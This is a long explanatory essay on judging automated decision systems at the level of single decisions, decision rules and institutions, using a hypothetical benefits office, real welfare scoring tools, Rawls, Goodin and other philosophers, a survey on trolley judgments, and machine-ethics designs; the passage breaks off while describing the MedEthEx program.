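# Evaluating automated decision systems ethically: single decisions and whole institutions

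## What is being judged: a decision, a rule or an institution

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or gives officials a score or recommendation to base their decisions on. Benefit agencies use these systems to choose which claims to check. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use them in decisions about loans, job applications, treatment and bail. Many of these systems make predictions by applying patterns from past cases to new people. Developers find these patterns by searching records for what went with some outcome, such as an unpaid loan or a false claim. Other systems carry out written rules in code, without learning from past cases.

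People evaluate automated decision systems ethically at two levels. In individual-level evaluation, they ask whether what a system did to one person on one occasion was morally right. In institutional-level evaluation, they ask whether the general rule behind the decision, and the organisation that applies the rule, are justified, given their effects on everyone and their authority to decide. The two are easy to confuse. For example, an applicant may complain that an office wronged her, and the office may reply that its error rate is low. Both may be right, because her complaint is about one decision and the error rate is about the office's decisions overall.

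Welfare agencies in several countries now run or test such software. In the United States, Michigan uses an AI tool to look for errors in food-aid cases before approving them. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, late 2026) reported that the tool had done 17,500 reviews within three months and that the state had not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Nevada has bought software that gives possible errors a risk score, West Virginia expects to have the same product fully running by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning for the same purpose. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). DWP withholds the number of requests it scores, but a report by the campaign group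 Big Brother Watch, *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, puts it at almost a million a year. In November 2026 DWP was also testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for one social grant unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Outside welfare, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of Americans lived in places where judges consulted risk scores in pretrial decisions.

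### Full automation and decision support

Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without any official considering the case. Decision support is an automated decision system whose output a human should consider before deciding. Some laws cover both. The Vermont General Assembly's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory* separates "automated final" systems from "automated support" systems and requires the state's digital agency to record which kind each one is. California's definition, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), includes scores, classifications and recommendations that "assist or replace" human discretion and materially affect people, but excludes things like spam filters. *Recruitment rewired*, a 2026 report on hiring by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the narrower term "automated decision-making"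 to mean only decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects.

For ethical purposes the wide definition is safer, because an organisation's own label for its system may be wrong. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's key finding that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. A recruiter who approves every automated rejection has turned decision support into automation. Staff may also disregard a system's advice. In a large pilot study described by Liu and colleagues, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but the caseworkers largely ignored it, which left the old procedure mostly in place.

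A system can also be both at once. DWP states that a human always decides and that its Advances model does no automated decision-making. That is true of the requests the model marks as high risk, which an employee reviews without seeing the risk rating or knowing that the model sent them. But the same document compares their payment times with those of requests "approved automatically". The software's output decides those requests, and no official considers them. The applicants have little reason to object because they get their money.

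### The benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 100,000 applications a year. Of these, 2,000 contain a serious error or fraud, and the other 98,000 are correct. The office has too few investigators to check them all, so it runs a model over every application. If the model flags an application, an investigator examines it and the office holds payment for six weeks. The office pays the rest without investigating them.

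A rate of 2% is close to real figures. In an answer published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP put benefit fraud at 2.2%. Broader measures are higher. American food aid had a payment error rate of 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, but that includes underpayments, and Blake notes that most errors are unintentional.

The score is the number the model computes for each application. In this office it runs from 0 to 1, and it is higher the more an application resembles past ones in which investigators found a serious error or fraud. The official transparency record for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* lists a similar output, the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, then out of every 100 applications with a score of 0.30, about 30 contain a serious error or fraud and about 70 do not. The score gives the odds for a group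 of similar applications, each of which is either correct or incorrect.

The threshold is the score above which the system acts on a case, here by starting an investigation and holding the payment. With a threshold of 0.30, an applicant who scores 0.31 waits six weeks, while one who scores 0.29 gets paid. Somebody at the office has to choose this number, because the model doesn't determine it. The lowest possible threshold would send all 2,000 bad applications to an investigator, but it would also make the 98,000 people with correct applications wait. The highest would delay nobody but pay out on all 2,000 bad applications. Between these extremes, raising the threshold makes fewer people with correct applications wait but pays out on more bad ones.

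A flagged application counts as a "positive", in the sense of a positive medical test. It is a true positive if it really contains a serious error or fraud, and a false positive if nothing is wrong with it. Unflagged applications divide in the same way:

| | Serious error or fraud (2,000 applications) | Correct (98,000 applications) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the threshold: investigation, six-week wait | True positive | False positive |
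| Below the threshold: payment without a check | False negative | True negative |

In an invented office, the true state of every application is stipulated. A real office has to find it out, and its error counts depend on how it does so. DWP treats a referral as correct when a human decision maker goes on to refuse the payment, so a mistaken refusal would count as a success for the model. False negatives are even harder to count, because an office can estimate their number only by checking some applications that the model did not flag. DWP sends its reviewers a random control group along with the high-risk requests, and reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample.

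In one example of a false positive, an applicant has filled in the form correctly and is entitled to the money, but the application scores above the threshold. The office holds the payment for six weeks, and the investigator finds nothing wrong. The investigator makes the final decision on whether the claim is valid, so the model is decision support for that question. But the harm to this applicant comes from the wait, which starts as soon as the score passes the threshold, before any official has looked at the file.

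### Three objects of judgment

An evaluator of this office can judge the single decision, the decision rule or the institution. The single decision is what the system does to one person on one occasion, in this case holding this applicant's payment for six weeks.

The decision rule is the policy that the system applies to everyone. It includes the threshold, the inputs (the facts about an application that go into the score) and the target (the outcome that the model predicts). The target is rarely the same as the goal. The office's goal is presumably to pay the right people the right amount, but its target is "an investigator found a serious error or fraud", for which it has records. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of police forces that want to predict crime and settle for predicting arrests, although many crimes never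 lead to one.

Rules also come about in different ways, which affects who can answer for them. Sometimes officials write the rule and programmers translate it into code. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that a programmer given a vague policy may decide alone what it means, and so end up making policy. Sometimes a developer trains a model to imitate officials' past decisions, good and bad. The invented office instead picks a target and uses the data to set how much each input counts. Most of the argument about what matters then has to be about the choice of target, which few applicants will ever hear about.

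The institution is the organisation that adopts the rule and acts on it, along with its legal powers, staff and appeal arrangements. An evaluator mainly needs to know whether it has legitimacy, meaning the right to decide, which is a separate matter from whether it decides well. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish legitimacy, which determines whether a system should have power over people at all, from fairness, which concerns how it should use that power. Institutional-level evaluation covers both the rule and the institution, but each needs its own verdict.

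Small changes to the benefits office example can produce different verdicts on the decision, the rule and the institution. Suppose that the legislature has authorised the office to hold payments, that appeals work, and that the threshold keeps the number of needless delays low. The model flags our applicant because two months' earnings don't match. The employer had corrected a payroll mistake and written to the office to explain, but the letter sits unopened in the file for six weeks. The rule and the institution may both be defensible, but the single decision is not, because the office made someone go without money while holding the proof that it owed the money. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention a real form on which an assessor answered no to a question about whether a sick person had any foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

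In another case, the applicant has forged a payslip. The model flags the application, the investigator spots the forgery and the office refuses the claim. That decision is right, but the score was high only because the applicant had recently moved to a poor district, and the office flags nearly everyone who moves there. The rule is bad even though it caught a forger, and an evaluator who looked only at this file would miss that. The office may have adopted the rule in good faith and with full legal authority, so an evaluator could still judge the institution acceptable.

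Finally, suppose the rule is repaired, so that its inputs are relevant and its threshold is reasonable. The office still correctly refuses the forger. But suppose also that the legislature gave the office power to pay benefits but not to withhold them based on a score, and that applicants have nobody to appeal to. The institution then fails, and better statistics will not fix that. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same point about facial analysis, arguing that narrowing the gap in error rates between racial groups does not address the fear that governments will use the technology for oppression.

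Automation makes it more important to judge the rule and the institution than it was when officials decided each case by hand. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, observe that norms that human decision makers used to interpret are now built into the system, so ethical deliberation shifts from particular situations to design and deployment. They adopt a definition of the system that includes "the entire environment surrounding its use". Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties have more than a vague relation to what happens to people.

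### The order of work

An evaluator can take the questions in this order:

1. Choose the level. Does the moral complaint concern what happened to one person, or the rule and the institution behind it?
2. Test the single decision against ethical principles. Do the principles permit holding this applicant's payment for six weeks? The methods come from machine ethics, the research field that tries to make machines reach morally acceptable decisions themselves.
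3. Test the single decision against people's moral judgments. Would people who considered the case find the treatment acceptable, and how much should their opinion count?
4. Judge the rule over everyone it applies to. Across all 100,000 applications, who gains, who waits, and can the office defend that pattern?
5. Judge the institution. Does the office have the right to decide in this way, and can applicants challenge it?
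6. Justify the result to people with different values. What reasons could the office offer that would be acceptable both to those who care most about stopping fraud and to those who care most about prompt payment?

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would put the fifth step first. They think that when an institution is unjust at its core, arguing about how it shares things out achieves nothing and may even help to keep it going. Stone and Mittelstadt also put legitimacy before fairness. They are right about priority, because an evaluator who already knows that the office has no power to withhold payments can stop there. But the evaluator usually starts with a complaint like our applicant's and doesn't know whether the office has that power. The earlier steps show how many people wait, whether anyone reads the letters in the file and who picked the threshold, and these facts are much of the evidence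 about the institution. When the evaluator works in this order, a favourable verdict on a decision or a rule stays provisional until they have examined the office itself.

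## Deciding which level a moral question belongs to

An applicant who has waited six weeks for her money might ask why the office held her payment or why it holds anyone's payment. These questions need different answers. If she asks the first and an official replies that checks protect public money, he has answered only the second.

The political philosopher John Rawls built an argument on this difference in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). He imagined a son asking his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail, the father says that it protects good people from bad people. The first answer is about what J did in the past, while the second is about the future effects of having jails.

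### Practices and the actions under them

Rawls uses the word "practice" for any activity whose rules set up roles, moves and penalties, such as a game, a trial or a parliament. A benefits system is a practice in this sense. He wanted to settle an old dispute about punishment. Retributivists think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did. Utilitarians, who judge things by their effects on everyone's welfare, think that punishment is acceptable only if it benefits society. Rawls's solution was that a judge should reason like a retributivist, asking whether this person broke the law and what penalty the law sets. A legislator should reason like a utilitarian, asking whether having that law, with that penalty, will serve society in the long run. The two don't conflict because they hold different offices.

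The solution has to answer a well-known objection to utilitarianism from the philosopher E. F. Carritt. He argued that if a very cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man, provided that everyone believed he was guilty. Rawls replies by asking who would decide this, and on what authority. An institution's rules would have to give someone the power to frame people, so Rawls describes such an institution and calls it "telishment". During a wave of similar crimes, senior judges may arrange the conviction of an innocent man whenever they think it best for society, after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of legislators.

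Described like this, telishment looks much worse. Nobody can easily check whether the officials are staying within their powers. People who hear of a conviction can't tell whether the convict was guilty, and start to wonder whether the same thing will happen to them. Rawls compares punishment to a price system, which discourages certain acts by attaching a known penalty to them. Telishment is more like a shop where prices change at random and customers learn the price after they have agreed to buy. He concludes that a utilitarian justification for telishment is "most unlikely".

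This conclusion depends on treating telishment as a public rule. Carritt's hanging has some appeal as a single secret act in terrible circumstances. But Rawls thinks it essential to a practice that people know its rules, and a rule that lets officials frame the innocent loses most of its supposed benefit once people know about it. The argument is still a prediction about effects. MIT OpenCourseWare's ethics course handout *Rawls, “Two Concepts of Rules”* raises the question of whether utilitarian reasoning would definitely rule out telishment or only if the facts happened to count against it.

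An office that held payments on applications it knew to be correct, in order to frighten other applicants into being careful, would be practising telishment on a small scale. An ordinary false positive is different because the office doesn't know that the application is correct, but there is an uncomfortable similarity. An applicant who can't find out what raises her score is like the customer who learns the price too late, and she can't avoid a hold by behaving well. The office may have good reason to hide the details of its model from fraudsters, but it could still publish that a score can stop a payment, how long the payment stops for, and who authorised this. The public needs at least that much information to assess the rule itself.

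### Questioning a good rule in a particular case

Rawls distinguishes two ideas of what a rule is. On the "summary" view, a rule summarizes past decisions in similar cases, and anyone may set it aside when a new case looks different. His example is the maxim that one shouldn't tell fatally ill people what is wrong with them. On the "practice" view, the rules create the actions they govern. For example, a person running across a field can be stealing a base only if they are playing baseball. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood the game. He can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but then he is arguing as a reformer of the game, not as a batter.

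A model trained on past cases is literally a summary of them, since its score reflects how similar applications turned out. It becomes part of a practice when the office decides that a score above the threshold stops payment. Offices can confuse the two, and the mistake matters to applicants. If an office calls its score "only a guide" but holds every payment with a score above the threshold, it is enforcing a much stricter rule than the one it defends.

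The MIT OpenCourseWare handout objects that the practice view may leave an official nothing to ask about an individual case. Someone can accept that J robbed a bank and that imprisoning bank robbers is a good practice, and still ask whether we ought to imprison J. Stealing a base is possible only under the rules of baseball, but people can lock a man in a room without any legal system, and he suffers whatever they call it. Similarly, six weeks without income may leave an applicant unable to pay rent, whether or not a regulation calls it a "hold".

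Rawls has a partial answer, because practices contain their own excuses and exceptions. Someone can't defend breaking a promise by saying that doing so was best on the whole, but he may be able to say that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences. The rules may also give a judge discretion to interpret or depart from a rule in a particular case. Rawls adds in his last footnote that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and that his account fits legal and similar arguments better than moral arguments in general.

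A benefits claim is close to a legal matter, so much of the account applies to it. An investigator shouldn't release a payment just because the money would do more good in this applicant's hands than in the treasury. If investigators did that, payments would depend on the sympathies of whoever opened the file. But the investigator can ask whether the rule was meant for a case like this, whether an exception applies, and whether the consequences are so severe that any sensible version of the rule would allow for them. The objection is right that accepting a rule doesn't end the moral questions about applying it, but as Rawls argues, it does limit the kinds of answer an official may give.

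Software makes this harder. A judge applying a rule can notice that something is wrong and stop, but in the invented office the hold is automatic, so nobody is in a position to notice. Unless the designers anticipated the exception and built it in, the applicant waits until an investigator reaches her case. An evaluator who finds a bad single decision should therefore ask whether anyone could have stopped it at the time.

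### Utilitarianism for officials

If judges and legislators need different reasons, perhaps public officials need a different moral theory from the rest of us. Goodin argues for something like this in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). He thinks utilitarianism can be a good guide to public affairs even if it is a poor guide to personal life, because the traits that make it objectionable in private are desirable in public office. Critics call utilitarianism impersonal, since it gives no special weight to one's own family and friends. A father should take special care to feed his own children, but an official who fed his own children first when distributing disaster relief would be corrupt. Critics also call it calculating. Nobody wants a friend who calculates the payoff from each kind gesture, but a minister who fails to work out the consequences is irresponsible. Goodin borrows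 an example from R. M. Hare, who thought the worst thing one could say about the British and French in the Suez crisis was that they acted without thinking.

Goodin also argues that officials have little choice but to choose general rules by their overall effects. Private individuals usually know a good deal about their own circumstances, while officials mostly know averages and aggregates. Legislators considering a seat belt law can be confident that it will save more lives than it takes, but they also know that a few people will die trapped in burning cars when the crash would otherwise have thrown them clear. They can't know who those people will be. People can also predict general rules, plan around them and apply them to their own conduct without expensive enforcement.

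Goodin rejects the complaint that it is "rule fetishism" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. He argues that much of a rule's benefit comes from other people being able to rely on it, and that an official who breaks it whenever that seems useful destroys this benefit. He thinks the same reasoning permits dropping the rule when following it would have truly grievous consequences. Much like Rawls's promiser, his officials can make exceptions in emergencies but cannot reconsider the rule in everyday cases.

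Scoring models weaken the argument from ignorance somewhat, because the office now has a number for every applicant, where Goodin's legislators had one average for everybody. But a score still describes a group. The unopened letter in our applicant's file is a more serious problem for Goodin, whose argument excuses officials only when they cannot know which individuals will lose out under a rule. Here, an official could have found out by opening the letter.

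Rawls himself raised a deeper objection in 1971, that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for her own later benefit, but an applicant who waits six weeks so that the public can save money gets no such return. Robert Nozick similarly argued that a person sacrificed for the benefit of others has only one life and receives no greater good in exchange.

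In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) defend utilitarianism against this by arguing that the people who benefit are separate persons too, each with only one life. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that it is sometimes right to impose a cost on one person for the sake of another. On their view, anyone who insists on compensation every time is claiming a veto over every policy that leaves them worse off. Goodin replies that utilitarian policies tend to be fairly egalitarian, because utilitarians count each person equally and extra money usually does less good for those who already have plenty. He adds that once people know officials are willing to sacrifice a few for the many, everyone worries about who will be next, and that anxiety cancels out the gain.

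The comparison with taxation helps the benefits office less than it seems to, because a hold, unlike a tax on high incomes, takes money from people who have very little. Goodin's point about money favours the applicant, who loses more by going without a payment than the treasury gains by keeping it for six weeks.

Goodin's point about anxiety works only if most people think they could be next. Suppose the office's holds fall mainly on people who have recently moved to a poor district. Everyone else can feel safe, so the fear that should restrain the office never spreads. A utilitarian official would count the losses of the people who moved, but the total might still favour the rule. Goodin gives a good reason to judge a decision rule by its overall effects, but he doesn't show that those effects are all an evaluator needs to consider.

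### Left turns and the basic structure

A moral question can change when one person's choice becomes a policy, as it does with self-driving cars. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, starts with left turns across oncoming traffic. They are among the most dangerous things a driver does, but the risk of any one turn is tiny, and few drivers think of it as a moral choice. For a developer who programs a large fleet, however, the small risks of many turns add up to a number of expected injuries. The cars could drive around the block instead, which is safer but slower. Developers face the same trade-off between safety and travel time when they decide how cars merge onto highways or whether to route them through school zones.

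The invented office raises the same issue as the left turn. A single applicant may find acceptable a one-in-a-hundred chance of waiting six weeks needlessly, but across 98,000 correct applications it means 980 people waiting that long.

The developer could deduce the right choice from a moral theory. A utilitarian would probably recommend the left turns if arriving sooner makes people happier overall. Himmelreich objects that we don't know which moral theory is correct, and that even if we did, people should have some freedom to act on their own beliefs and make mistakes. The developer could instead find out what people want. "The Moral Machine experiment" asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. But people's preferences can be unfair. Drivers may yield to pedestrians differently depending on the pedestrians' race, age and gender, and nobody should build that into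 a car. Surveys can also show how much people disagree without showing how to resolve the disagreement.

Himmelreich takes three further concerns from political philosophy: reasonable disagreement, agency and legitimate authority. Reasonable disagreement is lasting disagreement about values among people who reason competently and in good faith. It arises because most issues are complex and people have different life experiences. Agency matters because people should be free to decide some things for themselves. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat was wrong, we would still have to ask how far to regulate it. Legitimate authority concerns who has the right to regulate. Even with that agreement, a private company would have no right to regulate meat-eating.

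Himmelreich suggests letting passengers set some of the driving parameters. A benefits office could similarly let flagged applicants choose between sending more documents straight away and waiting for an investigator. That would respect their agency a little more, but it wouldn't settle who has the right to set the threshold.

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) offers a way to tell which systems need this kind of political scrutiny. It uses an idea from Rawls's later work, the "basic structure" of society, which is the way major institutions such as the constitution, property law and the economy fit together and distribute rights, duties and advantages. Rawls applied his principles of justice directly to the basic structure and left people freer to pursue their own aims elsewhere. Gabriel argues that these institutions consist of people and technology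 working together, and that AI now shapes some of them. Examples include software that determines welfare eligibility and systems used in bail, lending and insurance.

Gabriel gives two grounds for applying principles of justice to such systems. The first is "background justice". Over time, many separate transactions can produce so much inequality that some people have to accept whatever terms the rich and powerful offer them. Institutions such as welfare exist partly to prevent this, and algorithms increasingly run them. The second ground is that a practice has profound and pervasive effects on people's life chances. An automated benefits system plausibly meets both. Gabriel concludes that citizens should be able to know how the system works and what justifies it. An organisation's private goals are not enough of a justification, because public reason requires binding rules to be justified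 by reasons that people with different values could accept. Gabriel is less certain about systems outside the key institutions, such as search engines and recommendation systems. These probably have profound effects, but it is less clear that background justice depends on them.

Rawls's "difference principle" permits inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He called it a macro principle, meant for the arrangement of a whole society rather than for small decisions inside it. An investigator with two files can't cite it as a reason to pay the poorer applicant first. Even applying it to one office's model takes care. Gabriel suggests that AI systems in major institutions should make the worst-off as well off as they can, compared with alternative designs. But a strict threshold might come with generous benefits and fast appeals, and a lenient one with benefits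 too small to live on. The principle applies to the whole arrangement, so an evaluator who tests only the threshold against it may reach the wrong verdict.

### Where ethics stops and politics starts

Sand (2026), in *Where to Political Philosophy of Technology?*, rejects the view that ethics covers what one person does and political philosophy covers what happens when many actions add up. The left-turn example suggests this simple division, which Sand attributes to the philosopher Maarten Franssen.

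Sand objects that ethical theories have long dealt with aggregates. In an example from Derek Parfit, many fishermen share a lake. Each can catch more by not holding back, and each has only a trivial effect on any one of the others, but together they empty the lake and can't feed their children. A utilitarian can explain what they did wrong by counting the total harm, and a Kantian by asking whether each fisherman could rationally will that everyone acted as he did. Self-interest is the theory that fails in this case, so Sand thinks Franssen has drawn a line between self-interest and morality, not between ethics and politics.

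That might suggest that we don't need a separate political level. We could find the right ethical theory and have governments carry it out. Bernard Williams called this the "enactment model", and Shelly Kagan has described political philosophy as one branch of applied ethics. Sand accepts that utilitarianism could guide governments this way but doubts that it should, because many people would reject its demands. Aristotle thought that moral argument moves only those who are already fairly decent, and that the law must compel the rest. Sand objects that this assumes the people who refuse are wrong, when some may have good reasons.

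Sand draws on the philosopher Charles Larmore, who distinguishes having a reason to do something from having a reason to demand that others do it. Someone may have excellent reasons to give up meat but no good reason to force a neighbour to give it up. Larmore thinks political philosophy begins with this distinction and asks how to organise a common life with authority when even the most reasonable people disagree about morality.

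Sand adds urgency as a condition. He and his wife disagree about how to bring up their child, and both have reasonable views. They can keep talking, and if the school they choose turns out badly, they can pick another. Some public disagreements don't allow this, because leaving them unsettled leads to the worst result. Sand compares them to a couple's argument about which of two films to see that lasts until it is too late to see either.

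The threshold in the benefits office fits this account fairly well. Some people care most about stopping fraud and others about paying claimants on time. Both positions are reasonable, and the office has to use some number every day while people argue. But urgency can't be the whole explanation, because parents facing a school deadline can also have an urgent and reasonable disagreement, and it remains a family matter. The office can also change its threshold next month, so its choice is much easier to reverse than Sand's examples of climate change and the editing of inherited genes. The office is different because it imposes its answer on people who disagree, most of whom can't take their claim anywhere else. To explain why that matters, we have to add Himmelreich's concern about authority to Sand's account.

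On this view, the two levels differ because the disagreement, together with the power to override it, changes the kind of justification the office owes. The number of people affected doesn't create the divide, though adding up a rule's effects reveals harms that no single file shows, such as those to the 980 people in the example above.

### How people judge those who write the rule

The arguments so far come from philosophers and don't show whether ordinary people judge someone who writes a rule differently from someone who acts on the spot. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested a closely related question in August 2025 with 1,002 adults in the United States. Participants read about four miners on a runaway train that will crash and kill them all. Diverting it to a side track will save them but kill another miner working there. Each participant read one of four versions,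 which differed in who was being judged, and then said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should divert the train (or program the robot to) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A repairman at the scene | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot at the scene | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
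| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The differences among the four versions were statistically significant for both questions (p = 0.034 for permissibility and p = 0.006 for "should"). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the version had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. The repairman and the plain robot did not differ significantly on either question (p = 0.988 and p = 0.143). Mentioning the engineers made people less favourable to the robot, by 9.2 percentage points on permissibility (p = 0.029) and 10.4 on "should" (p = 0.008). The engineers themselves scored lower than the plain robot, by 8.1 points on permissibility (p = 0.053) and 13.4 on "should" (p = 0.001).

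The comparison between the repairman and the engineers matters most here, because he acts once and they decide in advance, but it also has the weakest evidence. Fewer people approved of the engineers than of the repairman, by 8.2 points on permissibility (p = 0.050) and 7.8 on "should" (p = 0.058), both very close to the conventional 0.05 threshold. The programmed robot scored 9.3 points below the repairman on permissibility (p = 0.027), but only 4.8 below on "should" (p = 0.233). With this many comparisons, a single result close to 0.05 is weak evidence.

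Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the drop. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, which the paper calls "institutionalization", or they may object to giving such a task to a machine, which it calls "delegated action". Only the first concerns the difference between a decision and a rule. Participants' written comments gave some support to the second. The idea that robots lack moral agency appeared in 12.4% of comments on the programmed robot, compared with 7.6% for the plain robot and 5.6% for the engineers. Chen and Xie used a language model to sort the comments and treat these results as tentative. The main percentages don't settle which explanation is right either. Permissibility fell about as far for the programmed robot as for the engineers, so a reminder that humans had designed the machine may have been enough to cause the drop, without any thought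 of policy.

Programming one robot is only partly like setting a policy. The story involved one train and five miners, whereas a benefits threshold applies to 100,000 applications from people the office can't identify when it chooses the number. The story didn't cover whether the engineers had the authority to decide, or whether the miners knew the rule and could object to it. It also didn't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit instructions or trained the robot on data, which could matter for a model like the office's, where nobody writes down how much each input should count.

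Even so, the direction of the result is awkward for Goodin. If people thought that those who make rules should be more willing to add up lives than those who act on the spot, the engineers should have scored higher than the repairman, but they scored lower. Goodin could reply that company engineers aren't public officials, and that his claim is about how officials ought to reason, not what the public thinks of them. That reply is fair, but officials who reason as he recommends may then have to explain their decisions to people who reason differently.

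### Assigning the applicant's complaint

An evaluator can find the right level for a complaint by asking what would have had to be different for the applicant not to have one.

- If the office could have put things right for this applicant while keeping its rule the same for everyone, the complaint is about the single decision.
- If the office would have had to treat everyone in her position differently, the complaint is about the decision rule.
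- If she would still have a complaint under the best rule the office could write, the complaint is about the institution.

If our applicant says, "You already had the letter," her complaint is about the single decision. Someone could have opened the letter and released the money without changing the threshold or any of the inputs. If she says that a mismatch between two months' earnings should never cost anyone six weeks' income, she is challenging the rule. An investigator can't resolve that complaint, and the people who chose the threshold and the length of the hold have to answer it. If she says that nobody gave the office the power to stop her money because of a score, she is challenging the institution, and lowering the error rate would not address her objection.

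She may well make all of these complaints in one angry letter, and the evaluator should then judge each one separately. The evaluator should also check that the office has answered the complaint she made, because officials often find it easier to defend the rule than to explain what happened to one file.

The test is harder to apply when the same failure keeps happening. One unopened letter is a mistake in one case, but if the office leaves every such letter unopened until the six weeks are over, ignoring letters has become part of how it treats everyone, regardless of the instructions in its manual. The applicant then has a complaint about the rule as well as about the single decision.

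## Testing a single decision against ethical principles

"You already had the letter" is a complaint about one decision, so the evaluator can start with machine ethics. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 attempts to build machines that decide ethically. An evaluator can instead use the methods to check a decision that an office has already made, by entering the facts and seeing whether the principles would have allowed it.

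In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor sorts machines by how much ethics they contain. His term "agents" covers software as well as robots.

- An ethical impact agent does good or harm, whatever its designers intended. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that has to give out the right amount.
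- An explicit ethical agent applies general ethical principles to different situations and can work out what to do when they conflict.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

The benefits office's scoring model is an ethical impact agent. It predicts errors and fraud but doesn't represent how six weeks without money affects a household. The office could make it an implicit ethical agent by adding a fixed limit, such as never holding a payment for more than two weeks. It would be an explicit ethical agent only if it weighed hardship against the risk to public money. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, thinks most current AI applications are implicit agents because their moral behaviour consists of safety constraints that engineers built in.

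*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) casts doubt on whether "machine ethics" is one consistent idea. A machine can "have an ethics" without any reflection under weak definitions, but there may not yet be any machines that meet the strong ones. An evaluator can leave that dispute open, because holding this payment was right or wrong whether or not the software understands ethics.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

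Allen, Smit and Wallach introduced the usual way of classifying these systems in *Artificial morality* (2005).

| Design | What it needs | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down: people write the principles and the program applies them | Principles precise enough to program, and the facts of each case | Read the rules, or prove mathematically that the program follows them |
| Bottom-up: the program learns from examples | Many examples with consistent labels | Test it on new cases and compare its answers with those of lay people, experts or the law |
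| Hybrid: the program combines written principles with learning | Some of each | Prove what they can about the explicit rules and test the rest |

Most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed are top-down, and slightly under a quarter are hybrids. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives two reasons to favour top-down designs: people can predict what the machine will do and scrutinise how it decided. Both matter to an applicant with no income. However, somebody has to turn imprecise moral knowledge into exact rules, and may lose or distort some of it. Bottom-up designs, which include systems trained on survey answers or ordinary text, skip that step but can learn the wrong rules from their examples.

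### A rule checker at work

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a top-down program for an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing. Its programmers gave it four principles, starting with the most serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. The program works in three steps.

1. It takes the list of landing sites within reach.
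2. It marks each site with the principles that landing there would violate. A field with people in it violates the principle about people. An empty public road violates the one about property, and so does a field with overhead power lines. An empty field violates nothing.
3. It picks the site with the fewest and least serious violations.

The aircraft therefore lands on the road only if it can't reach an empty field. Dennis and Fisher's team checked this for every combination of available sites using a model checker, a tool that goes through every possible run of a program.

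A checker for the benefits office could have two rules. The more serious is not to withhold money that the file shows the office owes. The other is to investigate every application above the threshold before paying it. For our applicant, holding the payment violates the more serious rule and paying violates only the other, so the checker would have the office pay. This result depends on somebody having read the employer's letter and recorded its contents. Until then, the file doesn't show that the office owes the money, so holding the payment violates neither rule and even a checker that works perfectly would approve it.

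### Learning a principle from agreed cases

A rule checker also needs somebody to decide which rules matter most. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried to learn this from cases that ethicists agreed on. They began with a utilitarian program called JEREMY, which multiplied how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person by how likely that was, and added up the results. Because utilitarianism can permit killing one person to save five, they preferred W. D. Ross's theory that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that each one holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross's only advice for telling which duty is stronger was to use intuition.

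Their next program, MedEthEx, handled one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor or nurse must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score on three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy), from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

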